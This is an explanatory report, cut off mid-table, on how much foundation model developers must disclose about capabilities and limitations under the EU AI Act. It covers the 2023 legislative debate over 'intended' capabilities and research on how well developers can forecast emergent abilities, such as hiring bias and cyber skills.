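# What developers can know about a foundation model's capabilities and limitations, and how much they should have to disclose

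## What is a foundation model developer asked to disclose, and to whom?

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that a developer trains on a very broad body of data and that other people can use for many purposes. The GPT, Claude and Gemini families are examples. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of these models to help others understand what the models can and cannot do. This is difficult because a developer does not design a foundation model's abilities one at a time and may not know all of them.

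The developer of a spam filter picks the task first, then trains the filter on emails that people have marked as spam and checks the result against more emails. The developer of a language model never has to decide whether the model is for translation or for contracts. The model learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text, and because that text includes translations, computer code, contracts and chess commentary, the model picks up some skill at all of them. Later training on human preferences makes it better at answering requests.

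The AI Act calls a foundation model a "general-purpose AI model". Under *Article 3*, such a model must display "significant generality" and be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission says a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. That is roughly the computation used to train a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The Commission allows that a model may meet these criteria without qualifying, or qualify without meeting them.

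### The parties, and a running example

Suppose a software firm with a dozen employees wants to sell a tool that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. Training its own model would cost far too much, so the firm pays for access to a foundation model whose developer did not have hiring in mind. Castleman and Shen (2026) note in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that many organisations screen CVs with general-purpose models they have not adapted to the task.

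In law, the developer is the model's *provider*, the body that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The small firm is a *downstream provider*, because it builds an AI system on a model. An employer that buys the tool and uses it to fill vacancies is a *deployer*. One company can have several of these roles, for example if a developer builds a chatbot on its own model. Training the model a little further on old CVs does not make the firm the model's provider, because the Commission sets the threshold at more than a third of the computation used in the original training.

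The developer has to know enough about its model to decide whether to release it, with which safeguards and on what terms. The small firm needs to know about a much narrower range of behaviour, but in more detail. According to *Recital 101* of the EU AI Act, on the European Commission's site, the firm needs this knowledge to fit the model into a product and to meet its own legal duties.

Those duties are heavy in hiring. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe almost exactly this tool in their employment examples and class it as high-risk, which brings extra obligations, even though recruiters can override the ranking. The Commission worries that the tool could push down or exclude candidates of a certain gender or with disabilities. The obligations now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned,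 according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A toolmaker can also end up in court. Workday, which sells human resources software, must face claims that its AI weeded out applicants at other companies, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

The employer needs to know how far to trust the ranking, for which jobs, and when to overrule it. *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in language models, cites an experiment in which people who received recommendations from a racially biased AI picked the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, whereas people without AI help chose candidates from each group at equal rates. A human who makes the final decision is therefore a weak safeguard if nobody has told them how the tool is biased.

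### Capabilities, limitations and propensities

A *capability* is something a model can do under some achievable conditions, which might include the right prompt, access to tools, more computing time or further training. If a model fails at a ranking task after a one-line request but succeeds after seeing five worked examples, it has the capability. *Elicitation* is evaluators' term for getting a model to show its best performance.

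A *limitation* is a task that a model cannot do, or does unreliably, under stated conditions. Castleman and Shen found one that matters a lot to the small firm. Many of the models they tested could not consistently pick the better qualified of two applicants. Castleman and Shen knew which applicant was better qualified because they had constructed the CVs for particular jobs. The models also did not reliably decline to choose when two applicants were equally qualified.

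A *propensity* is something a model tends to do without anyone asking for it. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts what a system can do with what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to hiring, in which a system is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has a bias for a certain gender or age. The system can produce the best assignment, and does so whenever gender and age are not involved, so a test of its ability on those cases would miss the bias.

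Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also give the difference a mathematical form. For capabilities they use a standard model from educational testing, in which the probability of success on a task is

σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the odds change as ability passes difficulty. When the two are equal the probability is one half, and more ability always helps. With propensities, both too little and too much can hurt, so the researchers multiply two such curves:

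A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of what the task tolerates, and A scales the peak to 1. In the researchers' example, a model chooses between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The $30 bet has the highest expected value, at $15, and a model can miss it by being too reckless or too timid. A developer cannot report a degree of caution as simply good or bad, because the right amount depends on the task, which the downstream firm chooses. In tests on six families of language models, capabilities and propensities together predicted behaviour better than either did alone.

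Legal texts do not distinguish these terms so clearly. Developers owe downstream providers information about "capabilities and limitations", with no mention of propensities. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act, has a chapter on the riskiest models. That chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists discriminatory bias and hallucination as propensities, along with "lack of performance reliability", which is a limitation in the sense above. A CV ranker's gender bias fits either term, since it is a tendency and also a failure to rank men and women fairly. So a duty about capabilities and limitations plausibly covers biases too, though the wording alone does not settle the question.

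### Three audiences

Downstream providers need information about a model to build a product that works and is lawful. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, developers must give them documentation without waiting for a request. The *Transparency Chapter* of the Code of Practice, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, also commits signatories to supply additional information that a downstream provider needs for a good understanding of the model, normally within 14 days of a request.

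Authorities need information to check whether companies obey the law. In the EU, these authorities are the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and national regulators, who request information through it. A regulator examining the CV tool, for example, may have to ask about a model that a different company made. Developers hand over this material only on request, and the recipients must keep it confidential, which is why authorities can see trade secrets that a customer cannot. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that governments also need information to vet the AI they buy and to learn what developers already do about safety before deciding whether to legislate.

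The public includes researchers, journalists and the applicants whose CVs go into the tool. Disclosing information to them lets them verify a developer's claims, and the California report argues that it also leads to better decisions by building a shared understanding of the technology. The AI Act requires much less disclosure to the public. Developers must publish a summary of their training content, and the Code merely encourages them to consider publishing the rest of their documentation.

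Developers' voluntary disclosures are patchy. The California report cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored major developers on their openness. They averaged 34% for training data, 31% for risk mitigations and 15% for the model's effects downstream. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) devotes 36 indicators to how people use a model and what the developer does about the consequences. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) found that almost all the model cards it examined, the short documents that developers often release with a model, state intended uses, while fewer discuss limitations or inappropriate uses.

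### Four possible scopes

After deciding who should receive a developer's disclosures, a legislator still has to choose among four options for how much the developer must disclose to them.

Under an *intended scope*, the developer discloses only what it meant the model to do. For example, it would disclose that the model can summarise long documents if it trained the model for this and advertises it. Article 3 defines the intended purpose of an AI system by what the provider has put in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the Commission's draft guidelines as presuming that a broadly marketed multi-purpose system has high-risk purposes, unless the provider has clearly excluded them in all its documents. This presumption concerns finished systems, not models, but a developer that sells its model "for any business task" may still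 struggle to argue later that it never intended it to be used for hiring.

A *known scope* covers everything the developer has in fact learned about the model. Say that one of its engineers, while testing something else, notices that the model marks down CVs with a two-year career gap. Hiring is not an intended use, so under an intended scope the developer could keep this to itself, and under a known scope it could not. (The known scope does not simply contain the intended one. A developer can intend its model to be good at Finnish and never have checked.)

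A developer that avoids looking would have little to report under a known scope. A *discoverable scope* also covers whatever a reasonable investigation would have shown. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) provides a plausible example. Earlier studies had suggested that a simple instruction against bias removed it in controlled tests. Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a company's name, text from its careers page and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Racial and gender biases then appeared in leading commercial and open models, with differences of up to 12% in interview rates. Any large developer could have run this test, but a regulator or court would have to decide whether a reasonable investigation would include it for a developer with no interest in hiring.

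A *complete scope* covers every capability and limitation, whether or not anyone could have found it. Three years after a model's release, for example, somebody might invent a prompting technique that lets it infer applicants' illnesses from their writing style. Under a complete scope, the developer would have broken the law by not disclosing that capability at release, even though nobody could have reported it then.

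### What the small firm can test, and what it has to ask

The firm can find out a lot by testing the model itself. It can send the model pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, a method economists have long used on human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) did this with 24,024 paired postings for each of 14 models, and a small firm could afford a smaller version. The firm would still need such tests if it deleted the names from real CVs. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 variants of 100 neutral CVs, hinting at ethnicity and gender only through details such as languages, hobbies and volunteering. The 18 models they tested could infer the groups well and favoured markers associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Asking a model to explain its choices sometimes made the bias worse.

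The firm can also check accuracy as Castleman and Shen did, with pairs in which it knows the better candidate, and it can repeat everything with its customers' real job advertisements. But its tests cover only the CVs it thought of and the model as it was that day. For the rest it depends on the developer:

- Which version of the model is it using, and when will that change? *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that the direction of hiring bias reversed across model generations, so a correction that the firm made for last year's model could make this year's worse.
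- Did the training data include the CVs that the firm wants to test with? A good score means little if the model has seen the test before, and Castleman and Shen built new CVs partly to get around this.
- What did the developer do about bias in the training data? The *Model Documentation Form*, a template that comes with the Code of Practice, has a field for this, but marks it for the authorities and not for downstream providers.
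- Has the developer, or another customer, already seen the model fail at something like hiring?
- Has the developer changed the model's internals to reduce bias? Karvonen and Marks did so by finding the patterns of internal activity that track race and gender and neutralising them. A firm that can only send text to a model and get text back has no way to do this or to check for it.
- Do the terms of use permit hiring in the first place?

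On one view, a developer should only have to tell such a firm about the model's intended capabilities and limitations, because no developer fully understands its model. On the opposing view, firms like this one most need to know about the unintended ones, and a developer can share what it knows, or could readily find out, without knowing everything.

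## Who proposed limiting disclosure to intended capabilities, and why?

The Polish Confederation Lewiatan, an employers' organisation, proposed limiting disclosure to intended capabilities in June 2023, while the EU institutions were negotiating the final wording of the AI Act. It was objecting to rules on foundation models that the European Parliament had just added. But the word "intended" had been central to the Act since its first draft.

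### From intended purpose to foundation models

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, it based the rules on an AI system's intended purpose. The Commission's wording, which the European Parliament (2024) later published alongside its own amendments, required the provider of a high-risk system to document the system's "capabilities and limitations in performance", including its expected accuracy "in relation to its intended purpose". The provider also had to list foreseeable unintended outcomes, but again "in view of the intended purpose". For a tool that ranks CVs, the provider would have to list a foreseeable bias against women, but not the software's unrelated capabilities.

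Responsibility also depended on intended purpose. A company that changed the intended purpose of someone else's high-risk system legally became its provider, replacing the original provider.

The Commission's draft had no separate rules for AI that people could use for almost anything. The Council, where the national governments negotiate, started to fill this gap under France's chairmanship. In May 2022 the French Presidency of the Council (2022) proposed a definition of a "general purpose AI system". Under its draft, providers of such systems were to cooperate "as appropriate" with the companies that made the final product, so that those companies could comply with the Act. This applied whether or not anyone might use the system for a high-risk purpose.

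The Council's position, adopted on 6 December 2022, went further. General-purpose systems that could be put to high-risk uses would have to meet requirements written for high-risk systems. The Commission would adapt those requirements later through implementing acts, a type of secondary legislation. Bitkom (2022), a German industry association, objected that this left a central question to the EU's administration, despite the possible consequences for companies.

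An explanatory paragraph in Parliament's internal draft of 14 April 2023, *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain*, noted that foundation models can do some tasks "for which they were not specifically developed and trained". The draft therefore called for extensive testing for "unforeseen vulnerabilities". It would also have required developers to check, through random samples, how their business customers intended to use the model and how they actually used it. Parliament left that last duty out of the article it eventually adopted.

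Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). A new Article 28b set out what a foundation model's developer had to do before release:

- identify and reduce "reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document any "non-mitigable" risks that remained
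- write "extensive technical documentation and intelligible instructions for use" for downstream providers
- register the model in an EU database.

Section C of Annex VIII listed what the register entry had to contain. Its sixth item was a description of the model's capabilities and limitations, including the reasonably foreseeable risks and what the developer had done about them. The developer also had to explain why it could not mitigate any remaining risks. Other items covered the model's benchmark performance and the results of internal and external testing.

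Read literally, the sixth item covered all of a model's capabilities. It did not contain the word "intended" or specify how hard a developer had to look, and "reasonably foreseeable" described only the risks. Article 28b softened this a little by telling developers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art" when they carried out their duties.

### Lewiatan's objection

Lewiatan's *EU AI Act* lists recommendations for the trilogues, the closed negotiations in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission agree on a final text. Lewiatan accepted that Parliament's idea of minimum standards for foundation models "could be followed", but only with significant changes, partly because it would be "inexact" to assume that developers fully understand a model's capabilities and limitations. It therefore recommended that legislators limit information requirements to "intended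 capabilities and limitations".

Lewiatan spent only two sentences on this point. It did not define an intended capability, and it offered no new wording for the sixth item of the annex. The phrase itself is ambiguous:

- If "intended" applies only to capabilities, a developer would still have to report every limitation, including poor performance at hiring.
- If it applies to limitations as well, it might mean limits that the developer built in on purpose, such as a refusal to give medical advice.
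- It might also mean the model's weaknesses at its intended tasks. On this reading, a developer that never had hiring in mind would owe the small firm nothing about how the model ranks applicants.

The third reading is the most natural because Lewiatan repeatedly tied duties to intended use in the rest of the paper. It worried that both Parliament and the Council wanted to impose duties on developers regardless of what people used their models for. It argued that developers "cannot predict all potential applications", so they cannot identify and mitigate every conceivable risk, and a law that requires them to do so is impossible to obey.

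In support of this, Lewiatan also argued that developers can deal only with risks they have identified. Its redraft of Article 28b therefore inserts "identified risks" and "known risks", and adds that developers must comply "to the best of their ability". Lewiatan further argued that deployers are better placed to reduce the risks because they decide what a system or model is for. The redraft makes downstream providers and deployers responsible for their own compliance when they provide or use the model.

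In the case of the CV tool, most of the burden would therefore fall on the small firm and its customers. Lewiatan endorsed the principle that whoever puts a system that is not high-risk to a high-risk use must comply with the Act. It also preferred the Council's list of high-risk uses in employment, which it considered narrower and clearer, but that list still included software that filters job applications and evaluates candidates. The firm's tool would have been on it. (Lewiatan also supported Parliament's condition that a listed system should count as high-risk only if it poses a significant risk of harm.)

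Lewiatan also considered "extensive technical documentation" a very broad demand that could violate trade secrets, so its redraft states that developers have no obligation to share confidential business material. It doubted that there were enough outside experts to assess models, and thought it too early to mention public benchmarks in a law when they were only just emerging. It opposed the register altogether because it thought the register would add nothing to the Act's objectives and nobody would know who had to register a model after a deployer had changed it. Parliament had put the description of capabilities and limitations in the register entry, so removing the register would have removed that requirement from the law. The limit to intended capabilities would then have mattered mainly for the documentation that developers write for downstream providers.

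Parliament did not dispute that foundation models are hard to predict. Its text exempted simpler tools from the new rules on the grounds that they are easier to interpret, "which makes their behaviour less unpredictable". Lewiatan quoted this passage and fully supported the exemption.

### Microsoft's alternative

Microsoft made a similar argument about risk but reached a different conclusion about information. In its paper *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (11 September 2023), the company argued that risks mostly depend on context. It said that a developer cannot reasonably foresee many of the specific uses of its model, and that only the deployer of a particular use can. Microsoft therefore asked legislators to replace "reasonably foreseeable" risks in Article 28b with "identified" ones, and "non-mitigable" risks with "known" ones.

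Suppose a developer has never tested its model on CVs. Other models have shown gender bias at this task, so a careful developer would probably expect the same of its own. Parliament's wording would require the developer to look into that risk and try to reduce it, whereas under Microsoft's wording the risk would not count until the developer had identified it.

Microsoft did not, however, ask to limit disclosure of capabilities and limitations to what the developer intended. It supported a duty to write documentation for downstream providers, but wanted the word "extensive" replaced with "appropriate". It wanted the documentation to focus on the provider's identity, the source of the training data, the model's capabilities and limitations, how to use the model and what affects its use. Microsoft also wanted protection for trade secrets and intellectual property. It did not object to the register,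 but wanted to exempt models that their developers do not place on the market.

Under the narrow reading of Lewiatan's limit, a developer could omit an accidental finding, such as the penalty for career gaps, from its documentation. Microsoft's wording gives no such reason to omit it, and the finding would arguably also be a "known" risk.

Microsoft was less strict about foreseeability elsewhere in the same paper. It drafted a new recital (an explanatory paragraph at the start of an EU law) with examples of information that could help downstream companies. These included the model's capabilities and limitations, detailed descriptions of relevant tests, known biases in the training data, and steps taken against "known and reasonably foreseeable risks". Microsoft therefore used in its recital the phrase it wanted to remove from the binding article, although the recital covered only risks that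 the supplier could reasonably mitigate and said that developers "may" provide this information.

Parliament had defined a foundation model as one that people can adapt to many tasks. Microsoft wanted to define it as one "intended to be" adapted and built into a range of applications, to separate models from finished products. This change would have affected which models the rules covered, not which capabilities a developer had to describe.

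### Other positions in late 2023

In its October 2023 paper *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, Google argued that developers should disclose how they manage risks, "but not the specific risks themselves". Developers would also disclose their methods and procedures for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but not the results. Google said that widely publishing a model's vulnerabilities could put people and organisations in danger, and that the results are valuable proprietary data. A small firm reading such a disclosure would learn that the developer had a process for finding bias, but not whether it had found any.

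Google was more hopeful about testing than Lewiatan. It compared performance tests to crash tests for cars and argued that benchmarks account even for risks "that are not yet known". It admitted that benchmarks for foundation models were at an early stage. It wanted industry and outside experts to develop them with the Commission through a code of practice.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) asked for much wider duties. The institute, which does independent research on data and AI, wanted the EU to adopt Article 28b in full and then strengthen it. Developers would notify regulators when they began large training runs, and disclose the computing power used and the results of capability evaluations. They would also supply the information in Annex VIII Section C, including the description of capabilities and limitations.

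The Ada Lovelace Institute agreed with Lewiatan that developers cannot foresee everything. It wrote that the risks of advanced foundation models are difficult to foresee, which makes it very hard to know how the models will behave in new environments, and concluded that more people should examine them. Independent auditors would assess each model before release, and the developer would have to prove that it was safe. The developer would release the model in stages, give approved researchers access to it, and let users report serious risks. The institute also cited an argument from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence that no single organisation can anticipate all the risks of a model with so many possible uses, so outside researchers need to take part.

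The institute also criticised an exception in the Council's text, Article 4c, because it appeared to let developers give up responsibility through a standard legal disclaimer. Downstream companies would then be fully responsible, without the resources or access to deal with every risk.

Some industry groups were also worried about those companies. The German AI Association (2023) represents more than 400 businesses, including both model developers and their customers. It warned that without sufficient documentation of a model's capabilities, companies that use the model for high-risk purposes face a liability they cannot adequately manage. Many of these companies are small, and they might avoid foundation models altogether or buy only from developers rich enough to promise to cover their legal costs, which would make the largest developers even stronger. The association asked for a clearly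 defined list of developers' minimum obligations to downstream providers.

It made this request during a dispute between governments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy had jointly opposed Parliament's plan to impose obligations on all foundation model developers. The German AI Association summarised their alternative as "mandatory self-regulation". It agreed with the three governments that the Act should concentrate on high-risk applications, but still wanted developers to give downstream companies enough documentation to comply with the law and manage their liability.

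In two joint statements that month, technology associations also wanted the rules to focus on information. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement* (2023) supported "recent moves by Member States" to restrict the rules for foundation models to transparency standards, and called for letting companies divide responsibilities among themselves. DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023), which six associations signed, called for a formal mechanism in the Act through which developers would share "relevant and necessary information" with deployers, including on model capabilities and limitations. Neither statement contains Lewiatan's limit to intended capabilities, though "relevant and necessary" leaves much room to dispute what a developer could omit.

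### The December 2023 compromise

The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) contains a merged text that the Council's Presidency presented to the member states on 28 November. Under this text, developers would have to give downstream providers enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The information had to include certain items "at a minimum", the first being the tasks that the model "is intended to perform". The word "intended" thus qualified part of the minimum, but not the broader requirement of a good understanding.

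In the same draft, the Council of the EU gave incomplete knowledge as a reason for stricter rules. It defined a class of highly capable models "with systemic risk" and explained that their outputs "may not be known and understood" when developers build and release the models. These developers would have extra duties to assess and reduce risks.

The version of 6 December, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, kept the sentence about a good understanding, which then passed into Article 53 of the final Act. The fate of the other disputed wording was mixed:

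| Subject | Positions during 2023 | Text of 6 December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and limitations | Parliament wanted a description in a register. Lewiatan wanted only "intended" ones. Microsoft accepted a description in the documentation. | Downstream providers must get a "good understanding" of them. "Intended" describes only the tasks in the minimum list. |
| Foreseeable risks | Parliament wanted developers to address "reasonably foreseeable" risks. Microsoft and Lewiatan preferred "identified" ones. | "Reasonably foreseeable" appears in the definition of systemic risk, so it matters for the most capable models. |
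| Amount of documentation | Parliament wrote "extensive". Microsoft preferred "appropriate". Lewiatan found "extensive" too broad. | "Extensive" is gone. Annexes list the minimum contents, which for the authorities' documentation apply "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". |
| Trade secrets | Microsoft and Lewiatan wanted protection in the article on foundation models. | The duty to inform downstream providers respects trade secrets and intellectual property. |
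| Register of all models | Parliament proposed it. Lewiatan opposed it. | Authorities can request technical documentation. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk only. |
| Independent experts | Parliament wanted them to help assess models. Microsoft and Lewiatan objected. | The developers' obligations do not mention them. |

Between the two drafts, the negotiators also reduced what developers of ordinary models had to do. Under the November draft, every developer had to evaluate its model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods and describe in detail how it had looked for limitations. Under the December draft, only developers of models with systemic risk had these duties, although every developer still had to record the results of any evaluation it did. The negotiators also removed the remark about outputs that nobody may know or understand. But they lowered the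 amount of training computation at which the law presumes a model to be highly capable, from 10^26 operations to 10^25, so that the stricter duties would apply to more models.

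## Can a developer predict what a model will be able to do?

A developer can predict fairly accurately how well a new model will do at its training objective, but much less accurately which skills it will pick up during training. Lewiatan's argument that developers "cannot predict all potential applications" was about what customers do with a model, which is a separate question from what the model will be able to do. Developers have to predict a model's abilities before and during training, when they decide how much to spend and which safeguards to prepare. By the time they owe anyone documentation, they have a finished model that they can test.

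### What training optimises

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the main phase of training, the model processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The *loss* is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 90% gives 0.11. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss over an enormous number of tokens. A model learns to add, for example, only because adding helps it predict texts that contain sums.

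The average loss falls in a very regular way as models grow. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind described it with a formula, one of several that researchers call *scaling laws*:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

L is the average loss on new text, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because several different words can often come next. A/N^a is the extra loss from limited parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set the size of these penalties, while a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Researchers estimate all five constants by training many smaller models. Hoffmann's team put a at about 0.34, so doubling the number of parameters removes about a fifth of the parameter penalty. A developer can then enter the N and D of a much larger model and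 estimate its loss before paying to train it.

The formula has no term for any particular skill, and the average loss can hide a large change in one. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and that learning to add cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 0.1. The model has become good at addition, but its average loss has fallen by only about 0.00005, too little to notice. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues for the same reason that averaging over tokens discards useful information. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that two models with nearly the same loss can differ substantially in their performance on tasks.

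After this phase, developers train their models further and choose some of the skills to teach, for example by rewarding code that passes a set of tests. But the skill of working out why a program fails is useful for breaking programs as well as fixing them.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In early 2022 Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic pointed out that a large model's loss is predictable but its specific abilities are not. They gave the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose 13-billion-parameter version got less than 10% of three-digit sums right, while the 175-billion-parameter version got about 80% right.

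In June 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues named such jumps, calling an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it (quoted in *Emergence*, 2025). When they tested models with a few worked examples in the prompt, they looked for tasks on which models did no better than chance up to a certain size and far better beyond it. They concluded that nobody could predict these abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

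Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. They found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two metrics, both of which give no credit for nearly correct answers. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, performance improved smoothly with model size.

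A simple calculation reproduces the effect. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result, it completes the task with probability p^10. The last column below is for a 32-step task.

| Success at each step | Success at a 10-step task | Success at a 32-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% | 3% |
| 99% | 90% | 72% |

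An evaluator who looks only at finished ten-step tasks sees a leap from 11% to 90%, while someone who checks each step sees a rise from 80% to 99%. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a real example with 32 steps, a simulated attack on a company's network. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, got through 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview got through 22. But Opus 4.6 never completed the attack, and Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. (Real steps differ in difficulty, and a model can often retry one, so p^32 is only a rough guide.)

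This helps a developer that measures the steps. If p is 0.9 and rising, a score of 35% on the whole task is about to improve a lot, even if last year's score was close to zero. But the developer still has to forecast p, and the formula does not explain why or when p rises. It also applies only to tasks that somebody has thought of and broken into steps. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) acknowledge in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that on some tasks, sudden improvements persist under other metrics. The leap is also real for a person who needs the whole task done, because a tool that completes one payroll run in ten is useless to them even if it scores well on the individual steps.

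*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) distinguishes sharp improvements with scale from abilities that a model was not specifically trained for. Both are called "emergent", but the argument about metrics applies only to the first. An ability can improve smoothly, and even predictably, without anyone having trained for it. The paper also notes that no theory yet lets researchers predict which tasks larger models will manage just by being larger.

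### Forecasts for particular tasks

Without such a theory, researchers fit curves to past results. Lourie and colleagues checked how often this works when the forecast starts from loss. They went back to 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Samir Gadre and colleagues, which had related a model's score y to its loss by a simple curve:

y = k·exp(c·x) + m.

Here x measures how badly the model predicts a chosen sample of text, and k, c and m are constants that researchers estimate for the task. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) fitted closely. On the rest, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend or jumped suddenly.

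The fit also depended on details that look minor. On a reading test called CoQA, one set of training data seemed better than another when the researchers measured x on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell irregularly in one study but followed a smooth curve in another, which used a different number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues drew on only two earlier projects, both with models far smaller than today's best. They expect that better techniques could overcome some of these problems.

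Some newer methods improve on it. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces the fixed curve with a small neural network trained on the past scores of many openly available models. The network's forecasts of accuracy on 66 tasks were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked on model families and tasks it had not been trained on. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts scores on popular benchmarks directly from the training budget, without using the loss, and finds that they follow regular curves.

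Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated how good a model can get after the usual further training, for a given amount of training computation. This is closer to what a developer needs to know when planning a model. They used results for thousands of models on six benchmarks to draw an S-shaped boundary that 98% of models should fall below. They drew it from older models and tested it on newer ones. On four of the benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of 98%. In mathematics, newer models kept exceeding it because training methods had improved.

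Those results are less reassuring than they first appear. A boundary that ignored computation missed its target by 3.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped one, so knowing the computation helped only modestly. Zhang and colleagues also compared old and new models only within the range of computation that both had used, which tests whether a forecast holds for newer models but not whether it holds for a model much larger than any before. And because a boundary describes the best models, a particular model may fall well short of it.

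Forecasting an ability that no existing model has is harder. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an approach by Charlie Snell and colleagues. They train small models specifically on the task, which makes the ability appear at a smaller size than it otherwise would. They then use the size of this shift to estimate when a larger model will have the ability without special training. The method works only up to about four times the scale of the models they test.

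Developers can also monitor a model's internal components while it trains. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random starting points. The models learned to continue repeated patterns at different times, but one internal component, which attends to the previous token, always formed first. The order in which the models formed this component almost perfectly matched the order in which they learned the skill (a rank correlation of 0.977). It typically gave 975 training steps of warning, or about 15% of the training run.

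Howe then tried to make the method fail by inventing an artificial language in which this component is useful for something else. The component formed in all ten models that Howe had prevented from learning the skill, so all ten warnings were false. A stricter signal that combined several internal signs gave no false alarms. But the method works only for skills that someone has already named and whose internal precursors researchers understand, and no one has identified such precursors for ranking CVs.

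For the strongest models, outsiders usually lack even the amount of training computation. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, therefore started from release dates. They first predicted how highly users would rate the best model at a future date, then converted the rating into a benchmark score. When they tried this on past models, the typical error was about 9.5 percentage points. In February 2025 they forecast results for January 2026, assuming that developers would work hard to get the best performance out of their models:

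- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, they forecast 87%. Bennett (2026), in *Claude Mythos Preview*, lists 80.8% for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic was using by February, and 93.9% for Mythos Preview in April, without specifying the version of SWE-bench. If it is the same version, the forecast was a little early.
- On Cybench, a set of security challenges, they forecast 66%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already passed this in October 2025 with 76.5%, though it had ten attempts at each challenge. By April 2026 Mythos Preview solved every challenge that Anthropic ran, on every attempt.

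The researchers had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they did not account for models that spend more computation on each answer. Over a year of very fast progress, their forecasts for bug fixing were close to the actual results, but their forecasts for security were much too low.

A developer may forecast better than these outside researchers. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the public evidence on 62 AI systems, notes that companies' private evaluations and training records may be much denser than that evidence. The failures of public forecasts therefore do not show that developers know as little.

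### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic decided against a general release largely because the model could find and exploit flaws in software. The company instead offered access to organisations that maintain important software. Security researchers distinguish between finding a flaw and writing an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to make the software do what an attacker wants.

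Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do these things, according to its employees Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They call the skills "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". Nobody outside the company can check the training records, but the difference from Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, was large on some tests and moderate on others:

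| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
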